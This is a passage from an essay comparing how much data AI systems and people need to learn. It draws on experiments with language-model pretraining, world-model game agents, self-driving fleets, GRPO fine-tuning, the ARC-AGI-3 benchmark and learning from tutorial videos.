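Kim and colleagues, by contrast, expect their fivefold saving to persist with more text. The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to. Qin and colleagues measured the benefit of repetition over a single pass, while Kim and colleagues compared two ways of training that both repeat the text. Repetition could therefore become less valuable for both methods while the ratio between them stayed at five. More than half of the saving Kim and colleagues found also came from ensembles, which Qin and colleagues didn't test. Between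 200 million and 1.6 billion tokens, R* falls by more than half according to the formula for repetition, while the saving Kim and colleagues measured stayed about fivefold.

The forecasts could still differ for very large models. If reusing text barely helps at that scale, ensembles would have to provide nearly all of the roughly fivefold saving that Kim and colleagues predict. None of these experiments comes close to that scale. Fifteen trillion tokens is over 9,000 times the largest amount Kim and colleagues used. Even a fivefold saving would leave most of the gap between how much data AI and people need.

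### Text with more structure

A developer can also use compute to create training data with patterns that a model would otherwise have trouble finding. In synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Yang and colleagues proposed in 2025, a model first learns how documents in a collection relate to each other. Given one document, it then writes a new one on a related subject, and the developer trains a model on both the original collection and the new text. Ordinary pretraining mostly learns patterns within each document, so the new text brings out information already in the collection. In their experiments, this method did better than repeating the original text for the same amount of training compute, but not as well as training on much more real text.

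Rewriting existing text can save compute as well as data. Qin and colleagues cite one study in which rewriting web pages in more structured styles made training about 3 times faster, and another in which adding about 30% rewritten text made it 5 to 10 times faster. However, a full accounting would include the compute used for rewriting and what the rewriting model had already learned.

Knoche cites the method of Lee and colleagues as saving both data and compute, and it doesn't depend on a model trained on more text. The simulated grids they used as a warm-up are neural cellular automata, in which a small neural network supplies the rule for how each cell changes at each step, based on the states of its neighbours. To predict the next pattern, the language model has to work out this hidden rule from the earlier patterns, which may be useful practice for language. The patterns contain no facts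 about the world and take little compute to generate. Both sides could cite the method as support, but its gains so far are much too small to explain the gap.

### Is loss the right measure?

All these savings assume that the goal is to reach the same loss, but people do poorly on that measure. In a 2022 experiment by Shlegeris and colleagues, people were worse at predicting the next token than even a small version of GPT-3. A person would need far more text than a model to reach the same loss, and probably couldn't do it in a lifetime.

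So an 8.5-fold saving at equal loss isn't quite comparable to the millionfold gap in the number of words people and models get. The saving measures how much less text a model would need to predict web pages equally well, while the gap concerns what people can do after hearing relatively few words. Loss averages over every token, including names, dates and stock phrases that a person could ignore. A method could improve a model's reasoning much more than its next-word prediction, and its effect on loss would then understate how much data it saved.

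Loss is still a useful guide to performance for models that learn in similar ways. Qin and colleagues found that models trained on new, repeated and paraphrased text all followed the same relationship between loss and performance on other tests. But none of their models learned in a fundamentally different way, so that relationship may not hold for a network like the one Gwern proposes, which he expects to forget most facts.

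There are exceptions even among ordinary models. Adding training on text with hidden tokens lowered the loss of Xu and colleagues' largest model by only 0.03. Its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, rose by 10.2 percentage points, but its score on school-level science questions rose by only 2.2. A single test can be misleading, and two of the eight measures did not improve.

Slowrun's longest run used roughly a child's worth of words, so its test scores are a useful check on the losses. The model correctly answered 49% of ARC-Easy, a set of relatively easy school science questions that mostly have four possible answers. On average across three tests, it did about as well as nanochat would with 16 times as much text, a slightly larger saving than the 12.9-fold saving measured by loss. A 12-year-old would probably do much better on ARC-Easy, but most 12-year-olds have also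 had science lessons.

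## Learning games and driving from little experience

AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II, first learned to copy 971,000 human games, about 18 years of play. Its agents then practised against each other. Knoche estimates from the speed of training that this added 13,300 years of play, or about 1,100 for each of the 12 learners that trained in parallel. A person can become competitive in well under a year.

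DeepMind could run as many copies of StarCraft as its computers could handle, so it had little reason to limit how many games its program played. Other researchers have set such limits, and several of their most successful programs practise in a world model, a learned simulator of the game.

### Practising inside a prediction

Designs differ, but most follow a cycle like this:

1. The program plays the real game for a while and records what it saw, what it did and what reward it got.
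2. It trains a network on these records to predict the next situation and reward from the current situation and action.
3. It practises inside the network. Starting from a recorded situation, it tries actions, gets predicted results, and adjusts its policy (the part that chooses actions) towards those with high predicted rewards.
4. It returns to the real game with the better policy, adds to its records, and trains on old and new records together.

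A program with 1,000 recorded situations from a game can simulate ten 15-step futures from each, which gives it 150,000 steps of practice without playing the game again.

How well this practice works depends on how accurate the predictions are. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) calculate how large the errors can become. Suppose a reward one step later counts for γ times as much, and each predicted reward is off by at most e. The program's estimate of its total reward can then be off by up to e/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.997, a typical setting for long tasks, that is about 333 times e. Mistakes in predicting the next situation add to this error, because each imagined step starts from the one before. Actual errors are usually far below these limits.

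Timor and colleagues also show that random errors in the rewards average out over many imagined attempts, but systematic errors don't. If the simulator has learned a rule wrongly, more practice in it won't help, and the program has to collect more real experience. A better policy takes the program to places it has never recorded, and *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) says a fixed simulator fails most often there. Compute can therefore replace some real experience, but not all of it.

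### Two hours of Atari

The standard test of learning from little play is Atari 100k, which gives a program 100,000 actions, about two hours, in each of 26 old video games. Researchers convert each score with a formula that *JEDI* (2026) sets out:

(program's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Random play gets 0 and the human reference gets 1. The human scores come from a professional player. According to *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026), this player could practise under the same limit.

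EfficientZero V2 (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts learning each game from random parameters. Before it acts, it uses its world model to try out several sequences of actions, concentrating on the promising ones. It then trains its policy to choose directly the action that came out best in the search. It also searches again from situations in old records, using its current model, so it can learn something new from the same moment of play. For recent records it relies more on the rewards it received, because the model's predictions are less reliable there.

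Wang and colleagues report a mean score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29, though the scores in their table give a mean of about 2.7 and a median of about 1.2. Both the mean and the median are above the human reference, but scores vary enormously from game to game.

| Game | Random | Human | EfficientZero V2 | Converted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 | 13.8 |
| Demon Attack | 152 | 1,971 | 22,774 | 12.4 |
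| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.8 | 1.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,251 | 0.29 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 | 0.001 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 | 0 |

The program beat the human score on 15 games and fell short on 11. Five games account for two-thirds of its mean score. On nine games, the human score was higher than every program's in Wang and colleagues' comparison.

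Knoche notes that the games programs win easily are mostly ones of quick reactions with frequent points. The games they lose tend to involve mazes, patience, or long searches before scoring any points. A world model helps little with those long searches, because a program that has never found a reward has no data to train its simulator to predict where rewards are. A person in the same position can guess that a key opens a door. An earlier program, Agent57, beat the human reference on all 57 games in a larger Atari collection with the help of rewards for novelty, but it didn't have to learn within two hours.

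Still, EfficientZero V2 is some of the best evidence for the view that AI needs more data than people because of the price of compute. In about half of these games, a program with no earlier experience used extra computation to do better than a person who had practised for a similar time.

Simply adding compute to an existing program has helped much less. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) started with BBF, a strong Atari program that doesn't practise in a world model, and measured the average of the middle half of its converted scores.

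| Program | Score | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| BBF | 0.84 | 1 |
| Five BBF networks that pool their estimates | 0.96 | 8 times |
| One BBF network, about five times larger | 0.72 | 14 times |

The larger network probably overfit. Feigenbaum and colleagues did not change the other settings, and the experiments on text showed that larger models can need much stronger weight decay. Even so, the better result was a gain of 0.12 for eight times the compute.

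It isn't clear that these programs use less compute than a person does. Each training run in *Horizon Imagination* (2026) took about 27 hours on an A100, a data-centre chip that can do roughly 3 × 10^14 operations a second, so a run used at most 3 × 10^19 operations. During two hours of play, a brain would do about 7 × 10^18 operations if we count ten a second per synapse, or about 240 times the chip's maximum if we count 10,000.

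### Diamonds from recordings

Minecraft is much harder than Atari. To get a diamond, a player has to gather wood, make a series of tools and dig deep underground, in a world that is different each time. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced Dreamer 3, the first program to find diamonds without recordings of human play or a specially designed sequence of lessons. It needed up to 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play.

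Its successor, Dreamer 4, never played the real game during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of recordings by paid players. They first trained a world model to predict the video, then trained a policy to copy useful behaviour and a second predictor to recognise rewards. Finally, the policy practised inside the world model. In 1,000 test games of an hour each, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found diamonds 0.7% of the time.

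An earlier OpenAI program, VPT, learned from 270,000 hours of YouTube video, about 100 times as much, and rarely got beyond making sticks. The world model explains only part of the advantage over VPT, because a program that only copied the paid players also beat it. Practice inside the model improved the results further and helped most with the hardest steps.

A person using the simulator completed 14 of 16 small tasks, such as building a wall, though it kept track of only the last 9.6 seconds. When it was trained with records of the players' key presses for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, it predicted the results of actions almost as well as when it had records for all of them. So a simulator might be able to learn most of what it needs from ordinary video, which is cheap.

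Dreamer 4 used far less data than VPT, but it did not learn the way a person does. Watching its recordings for 16 hours a day would take about five months, and Hafner and colleagues also gave it the sequence of smaller tasks that leads to a diamond. The world model had 2 billion parameters, and they trained their models on 256 to 1,024 of Google's specialised chips.

Researchers at MIT have since built Mirror, described in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). One network generates a short video of what an expert would do next, and another predicts which keys would produce it. The program presses those keys, records what happens, and trains the second network on the result. When it learned from recordings alone, Mirror found diamonds nearly eight times as often as Dreamer 4. In another test, it beat other learning programs at finding caves and making waterfalls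 after only five hours of its own play. But those five hours don't include the 2,946 hours of Minecraft video it also learned from, or whatever its 14-billion-parameter video model had learned before that.

Language models can now go further by using what they already know. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) describes agents that defeated Minecraft's final boss by writing programs to play the game. This is little evidence of how quickly they could learn an unfamiliar game. World models usually need 10,000 to 100 million interactions to learn a new environment. But Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026) report in *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* that a world model pretrained on other games learned about half of the rules it encountered after seeing each one in effect about 80 times.

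### Do imagined games count?

Byrnes doesn't accept that programs like EfficientZero have matched human learning. He gives the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing 40 million games against itself. If someone showed that AlphaZero needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have played the rest "in its head", Byrnes would find that interesting, but he would still consider the 40 million games an important fact about how it learns.

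Someone who played ten games of chess a day for 20 years would play 73,000 games. The imaginary AlphaZero needed 1/730 as many if only real games count, but about 550 times as many if every game counts.

Counting only real experience, as Knoche does, shows how much a developer has to collect. That amount may matter more than anything else for a robot that breaks things or a car that can kill someone. This count is also the right one for testing whether compute can replace data, since imagined games are one way of using compute.

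Byrnes's count is better for judging whether the program learns like a person, because a learner that needs millions of attempts, real or imagined, learns little from each one. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes imagined attempts as "additional training data". But a fair comparison would also include whatever people rehearse in their heads, and nobody knows how much that is. A commenter suggested that people might unconsciously run very fast simulations, but Byrnes said he didn't find that plausible.

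People may also need less rehearsal because they plan in larger steps. Someone playing Minecraft can think "get iron, then dig down" without imagining thousands of key presses. The commenter who suggested unconscious simulations considers this crucial to human learning and says that few systems combine such planning with a world model. If that is what current methods lack, the missing capacity would be fairly specific, and a program that had it might need less compute as well as less data.

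The compute that imagined practice requires also helps explain why developers of language models seldom use it. Running a piece of code to see whether it works usually takes less compute, and is more accurate, than having a large network predict the result. A learned simulator is much more useful for driving, because real driving is slow and dangerous.

### Learning to drive

A teenager can learn to drive with 20 to 30 hours of practice, or at most 900 miles at 30 miles an hour. According to Knoche, Waymo's cars had driven about 200 million miles autonomously as of June 2026, and Tesla's customers had driven 10 billion with its supervised self-driving software. The last column compares these distances with a teenager's whole life, assuming 80,000 waking hours by age 16.

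| | Miles | Hours at 30 mph | Compared with 30 hours of lessons | Compared with 16 years awake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 200 million | 6.7 million | 220,000 times | 80 times |
| Tesla | 10 billion | 330 million | 11 million times | 4,000 times |

Dwarkesh says the two companies needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as the teenager, even counting those 16 years. That range fits Tesla's total but not Waymo's real miles. Waymo would fall within it only if simulated driving counted too, which raises the same dispute as counting imagined games.

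Fleet mileage is a poor measure of how much data a car needs to learn to drive. The cars could already drive when they covered those miles, and a company may have no use for most of the uneventful ones. Waymo and Tesla also want their cars to be much safer than a new teenage driver. Even if the cars had learned to drive in a day, a company would need a great many miles to show that they were safe, because serious crashes are rare.

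The lack of a world model can't explain the gap here, because Waymo and Tesla both train their driving systems in learned simulators. Waymo's system trains on billions of miles in a simulator based on Genie 3, a DeepMind world model, and Tesla's trains in one built from its customers' video. Knoche thinks the main limit is the computer in the car. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at four bits each, which is several thousand times fewer than the brain's synapses. A typical server for a large language model has about 1,100 gigabytes. Knoche expects a small model to need far more driving than a large one to reach the same standard, and thinks a really reliable car may need better hardware.

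Byrnes rejected this explanation without saying why, but there are good reasons to reject it. The limit applies only to the model that runs in the finished car. A developer could train an enormous model on a few hours of driving, run it in a data centre, and train a small model to imitate it. Even if the small model drove badly, the large one could still show that an AI can learn to drive from about as little experience as people need.

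The Chinchilla formula raises another difficulty, if driving follows a similar law. A much larger model could match Waymo's cars with 220,000 times less driving only if the small model in those cars had about 30 times as much error from its lack of parameters as from its lack of data. Collecting more miles would then barely improve the small model, yet Knoche credits more miles with some of the recent progress.

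Running Byrnes's driving challenge as an experiment could help distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would give a general learning system the 18 years of general experience and 30 hours in real cars that he describes. They would repeat this with larger models and more computation but the same experience, and let the models run on a server. They would then test each version in unfamiliar towns, using a realistic simulator or a safety driver, and compare its driving with that of people who had just finished their lessons.

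If the largest versions drove as well as the new drivers, Byrnes would be wrong about known methods. The researchers could then compress the best model to fit in 16 gigabytes. If compression made it drive much worse, Knoche would be right that the car's computer is a serious limit. But if performance levelled off well below that of the new drivers as compute increased, neither the car's memory nor the price of training would be a good explanation for the methods tested.

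Knoche's bet is an easier version because it allows about two years of driving. He would enlarge EfficientZero V2, a game-playing system, and the enlarged system would need more than 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's computer. If two years means driving around the clock at 30 miles an hour, the system would cover about 530,000 miles. If it succeeded, it would have needed nearly 400 times fewer miles than Waymo, but still almost 600 times as much practice as the teenager.

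## Learning something new after training

An educated adult and a pretrained model both know a great deal before they start a new task. Comparing how they learn it avoids most of the arguments about evolution, childhood and the senses, so it is probably the fairest comparison available. Dwarkesh thinks the model is still far behind the adult.

### What each new skill costs

For the sake of argument, Dwarkesh accepts that the trillions of tokens used in pretraining might only make up for what evolution gave people. If that explained the whole gap, a pretrained model should need little further training to learn a new skill. But Dwarkesh says it still needs hundreds of experts per skill and up to thousands of attempts per task, whereas a trained programmer can learn another language without a hundred professors. He compares the model to a student who needs decades of courses and millions of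 exercises to learn how to polish a Word file. He concludes that people learn much more efficiently, since prior knowledge can't explain the difference.

Like Byrnes, he also points to how quickly people learn to operate an unfamiliar robot. Developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, and their robots still can't do complex, open-ended work. But the person starts with a lifetime of practice at reaching for things and picking them up, which a model trained on text and pictures lacks.

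The programming example is fairer, but Dwarkesh gives no experiment to support it. It's also hard to check, because pretraining covers nearly every language that programmers use. Companies hire experts to make a model reliable enough to sell to thousands of clients, a higher standard than anyone expects of a person who has just finished a course. Dwarkesh doesn't estimate how much expert help a model would need to reach the lower standard.

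### Why one task takes so many attempts

Dwarkesh's figure for attempts refers to GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. GRPO compares each attempt's score with the average for a group of attempts at the same task, then makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts and two pass. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average score is 0.2 and the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are, is 0.4. Each passing attempt gets a weight of (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = 2, and each failing attempt gets (0 − 0.2)/0.4 = −0.5. If all ten had failed, every score would have equalled the average and the model would have learned nothing.

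Hard tasks therefore need large groups of attempts. If a model has a 1% chance of passing on each attempt, a group of 8 will include a pass only 8% of the time, while a group of 300 will include one 95% of the time.

A pass or a failure also carries very little information. With a 1% chance of passing, each result supplies about 0.08 bits on average, so 1,000 attempts supply about 80 bits. A teacher's 20-token comment would carry as much, at Knoche's estimate of 4 bits per token. The comment could also point to the exact mistake. Basic GRPO gives the same credit to every token in a passing attempt, including those that made the attempt worse, so the useful choices stand out only after many attempts.

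This is a wasteful way to learn from an attempt, but more attempts require more compute, not more human work. A company can run a model 1,000 times on one task and only has to collect that task once. The large number of attempts fits the compute-cost explanation quite well. The hundreds of experts are harder to explain that way, and they are the stronger part of Dwarkesh's argument.

### Learning from a prompt and learning for good

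In-context learning is the obvious counterexample. A programmer can paste the manual for an unfamiliar programming interface into a prompt, or define a new notation, and a good model can often use it correctly after one reading. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in the card game Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. The game is a sequel, so whatever the model knew about the original probably helped.

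A model's parameters stay the same during a conversation, so when the conversation ends, the model loses what it worked out. Someone can supply the same text next time, but the model has to process it again, and the text has to fit within the limited amount the model can take in at once. By contrast, a programmer who has used a language for a year remembers mistakes from that year without having to reread them.

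Developers can make new knowledge last by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on the new material. *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t* (Han and McClelland, 2025) compared fine-tuning and in-context learning with how people learn the same facts. The facts were made-up rankings of five famous Americans by chess skill, for instance with Lincoln first and Einstein second. Learners saw eight true-or-false statements about neighbours in the ranking many times, along with the right answers. The two names in each pair always appeared in the same order. A final test covered every pair in both orders.

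The researchers gave this task to 72 people and to three language models, DeepSeek 67B Chat, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. With the statements in the prompt, the models were more than 90% accurate within two rounds. People took ten rounds on average, and fine-tuned models took 35.

On the final test, people averaged 86 to 90%, depending on the ranking, and fine-tuned models 73 to 79%. The fine-tuned models retained all the statements they had trained on, but did no better than chance when the names were swapped. A model that had learned that Lincoln was better than Einstein couldn't reliably answer whether Einstein was worse than Lincoln. Models given the statements in the prompt did better, but not as well as people.

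The human average leaves out a quarter of the participants, who hadn't learned the original statements well enough. Even so, many of those who remained, unlike the models, combined the statements into one ranked list without anyone suggesting it. They scored about ten percentage points higher than the other participants who remained. When Han and McClelland put the ranked list in the prompt, Llama 3.1 answered almost perfectly, so it could use the list even though it hadn't made one itself.

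One could call this a missing capacity, but making the list is also a way of doing more computation on the same eight statements. A developer could have a model think about new material, write down what follows from it, and then train it on the result. Han and McClelland didn't try this. They used models older than those trained to reason at length, and tried only a few fine-tuning settings. Their experiment is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning wastes data, but weaker evidence that extra compute couldn't fix the problem.

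### Single examples and free choices

Models can also generalise less than people do from examples in a prompt. In the number game, a player sees one or more numbers that share some property and judges which other numbers from 1 to 100 belong with them. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) compared the answers of OpenAI's o1-mini on 255 sets of examples with existing data from people. After seeing a single number, people accepted some nearby numbers and some that fitted a rule, such as multiples of 5, while the model mostly accepted only the number it had seen.

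With more examples, o1-mini caught up with people. Bazigaran and Sohn compared both sets of answers with the predictions of a statistical model that weighs many possible rules and ranges. With four examples, o1-mini's answers were about as close to those predictions as people's were. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-8B generalised less well than o1-mini.

There is no right answer after one example, though. The number 15 could stand for multiples of 5, odd numbers or numbers near 15, so o1-mini's caution wasn't a mistake. The human results also average at least nine people, who may each have guessed differently, while the o1-mini results average ten runs of the same model. Some of the apparent flexibility could therefore come from differences between people. Bazigaran and Sohn suggest testing newer models, which would be worthwhile because o1-mini is a small model from 2024.

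In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let learners choose what to practise. On each of 144 turns, a player picked one of six potions and guessed the two or four ingredients it needed, in order. The game then showed whether the guess was right. A surprise test at the end covered all six recipes and two new ones that players could work out from the others. The researchers compared 175 people with 50 runs of each model, including Centaur, a model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments.

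| Player | Correct during free play | Correct on the six recipes | Correct on the new recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 10% |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 6% |

GPT-5 usually found the recipe for one easy potion and kept making it. Nobody had asked it to learn all six recipes, so its low test score may reflect its strategy more than its ability to learn. Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly all the recipes in the same number of turns as people had, but it had the advantage of a prompt that included every earlier guess, while people had to remember theirs.

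The settings also affected the results. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, but asking it to reason step by step raised its score on the six recipes to only 32%. Claude's score rose from 16% to 36% when Molinaro and colleagues replaced the potions with acrobatic moves but kept the game's structure the same. They also had GPT-5.4 play using the same screen that people used, and reached the same conclusions.

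Many people learned recipes they didn't need, even though they got no reward for it. If most models lack this curiosity, they will miss information they could easily have learned from. That would be a real but fairly specific difference in learning, and Knoche already lists curiosity among the drives that developers can copy.

### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI tests measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems, following Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills. In ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The best models scored 3.0% in May 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's own results table listed a score of 95.0%.

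ARC-AGI-3, which the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, uses small turn-based games instead. Players get no instructions and must find out what the controls do, what the rules are and how to win. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), lists data, time, compute and risk as possible measures of a learner's efficiency, but the test counts only the actions a player takes in a game it hasn't seen before. The test is especially relevant here because its score depends on how much experience a system needs, regardless of how much it computes between moves.

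According to *Schema* (2026), there are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for official tests and 55 private ones for a competition. Later levels in a game count for more. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set each level's baseline at the median number of actions among those who completed it. A system that takes more actions than the baseline scores (h/a)² for the level, where h is the baseline and a is the number of actions the system took. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% of the credit. At ten times as many, it would get 1%.

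A score of 100% is well above what a typical person would get, because the baseline leaves out people who never finished a level and the formula heavily penalizes slow play. OpenAI estimates from the game records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### How the score depends on memory

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best score was 0.50%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for OpenAI's newest model with two harnesses, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, while the Provider Adapter uses memory features designed by the model's developer. The table gives some of the scores on the semi-private games, with the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars.

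| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

OpenAI had already explained in July why memory matters so much. The official harness then discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and kept only a record of its moves with brief notes. Once the record grew long enough, the harness dropped the oldest moves too. OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning and to summarise the record when it became too long. With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

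TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely quoted comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol got that score with the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 7.8% with 62.7%, still a very large improvement. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* adds that rival developers can't use OpenAI's adapter.

The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with a person, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago and would also do badly if they forgot it after every move.

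With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI to need many more actions than people, even on games it could solve. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, ARC Prize president Greg Kamradt calls the result "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". ARC Prize doesn't appear to have published a higher score with either harness since.

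This is strong evidence against the claim that a trained model always needs far more experience than a person to learn something new. Astra kept compact notes on the objects, rules and unfinished plans in each game, using a shorthand it made up as it played. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote its own planning programs. For one maze game, it first wrote a route-finding program, then added others for combat and for predicting the guards' movements.

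However, the games are small and predictable, and each has a definite goal. ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world and that it isn't claiming Astra is AGI. The action count also leaves out any practice on similar games during training. The games Astra played were unfamiliar, but the 25 public ones show the format, and a company could build thousands of others for practice. ARC Prize tested only the finished model, so we can't tell from its results how much of the improvement came from such practice and how much from a better general ability to learn. People have often played video games before too, though probably not thousands built to resemble the test.

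ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $342 per game if it covered each of the 55 semi-private games once. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed. Astra needed less experience than most people but cost roughly 20 times as much, as the compute-cost explanation would predict. However, the price of using a model is only a rough guide to its compute, and most of a tester's fee pays for their time. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to run a brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

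### Keeping what a model has learned

Astra's parameters stay the same however many games it plays, so ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test lasting learning. Continual learning methods let a system keep improving after release. One way is repeated fine-tuning, but this is expensive for large models, and training on new material can damage older skills. Another is to keep the parameters fixed and give the model a memory it can consult.

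Zhao, Fountas and Wang (2026), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?*, tested such a memory on chess openings. Their system turns videos into a textbook in several steps:

1. It writes questions about what the teacher explains in each video, and keeps the ones that the model can't already answer.
2. It writes textbook chapters from the videos and tests the model on the questions again, this time with the book.
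3. It rewrites the chapters behind any wrong answers, and keeps a change only if the model's score improves.
4. When a new question comes up, the model reads the table of contents and opens up to three chapters.

GPT-5.2 wrote the book from 48 videos, about 15 hours in total. Zhao and colleagues then tested four models on 110 multiple-choice questions from other videos. For comparison, they also let the models search the videos' subtitles.

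| Model | No videos | Subtitle search | Textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37% | 37% | 65% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32% | 35% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 49% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 42% | 55% |

The models improved a good deal from teaching videos that a person could watch in a weekend. Much of the improvement came from spending more computation on the same videos. When Gemini 3 Flash built the book, it made an average of 102 model calls per video and processed about 245,000 tokens of input, roughly 19 times the length of the subtitles. This cost only about 38 cents per video.

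The book also helped in real play. GPT-5.2 with the book had a better position than GPT-5.2 without it in 69% of games after three moves, and in 62.5% after five. In a second test, 16 videos about new Photoshop features raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's score from 21% to 50%.

Finding the right chapter is still a problem. The three chosen chapters included the opening that a question was about only half the time. An experienced chess player would recognise most of these openings at once.

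Zhao and colleagues also watched the videos and took the test. They scored higher than the models' average and reported that people often needed only one good video to learn an opening. The comparison was small and informal, and the participants had designed the test, so it can't show how large the difference is. But it suggests that people still learn more from each lesson, even when a model can use extra compute to study it.

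None of these experiments tested GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show whether its success at unfamiliar games extends to learning facts from a few statements or chess from a few videos. One advantage of the textbook over human memory is that the other three models could use GPT-5.2's copy without studying the videos again.

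## Whether slow learners can make discoveries

If original discovery depends on learning from little data, AI systems might master everything people already know and still produce no novel insights, meaning results that are new to their field and not just to whoever found them. For example, a student who rediscovers an old proof has had an insight that isn't novel in this sense.

People reach novel results in several ways, and some of them demand more of a learner than others:

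- **Recombining known ideas:** someone applies an idea where nobody had applied it before, such as a technique from geometry that settles a question about whole numbers.
- **Search:** someone tries many candidates until one works, as when chemists test thousands of compounds to find one that kills a bacterium.
- **Forming a new concept from few observations:** someone invents an idea to explain a handful of puzzling facts. In 1900 Max Planck accounted for measurements of the light from hot objects by supposing that energy comes in fixed amounts, an idea that later grew into quantum physics.

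Many discoveries mix these. Data efficiency should matter most for forming concepts, because the learner has so little to go on.

### From the data gap to a limit on insight

The argument that slow learners can't make discoveries needs three premises:

1. At the edge of knowledge there is little data.
2. Current systems need a lot of data to become competent.
3. To discover something in a new area, a system first has to become competent by learning from data about that area.

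It follows that current systems can't make discoveries at the edge of knowledge. This conclusion depends on the third premise, which is easy to overlook.

The first premise is true of some fields. Doctors who meet a new disease have only the first few patients to learn from. But many open questions belong to fields with plenty of data. Biologists have databases of billions of gene sequences but know the function of only a fraction of the genes. In mathematics, a system can also produce its own data by working out examples, then look for patterns in them.

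Whether the second premise is true depends on whether pretraining data counts. Pretraining takes trillions of tokens, but after it, GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people. Gwern also points to an experiment in which models learned to translate an unfamiliar language from one grammar book. He adds that, in theory, a learner can need far less data if it chooses its own, as a scientist does by choosing experiments. The premise is stronger for lasting learning, because fine-tuning still uses data inefficiently.

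The third premise is the weakest. An unsolved problem in mathematics has no worked solutions to learn from, so anyone who solves it has to rely on techniques learned from other problems. A language model's training data covers more techniques than any mathematician has read about, which could be an advantage. The premise is more plausible for forming concepts, because the idea a system needs may not appear anywhere in its training data. So the argument doesn't rule out discovery by recombination or search, but it could still hold for new concepts.

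### Daydreaming and its price

In 2025 the argument seemed to fit the facts. Contributors to LessWrong debated a claim that language models had never proved a theorem anyone cared about or made a new connection in any science. Some offered a few small counterexamples and said the better question was whether models could produce and recognise insights as reliably as scientists do.

Some claims of success also turned out to be wrong. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing solutions that were unknown to Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing the problems.

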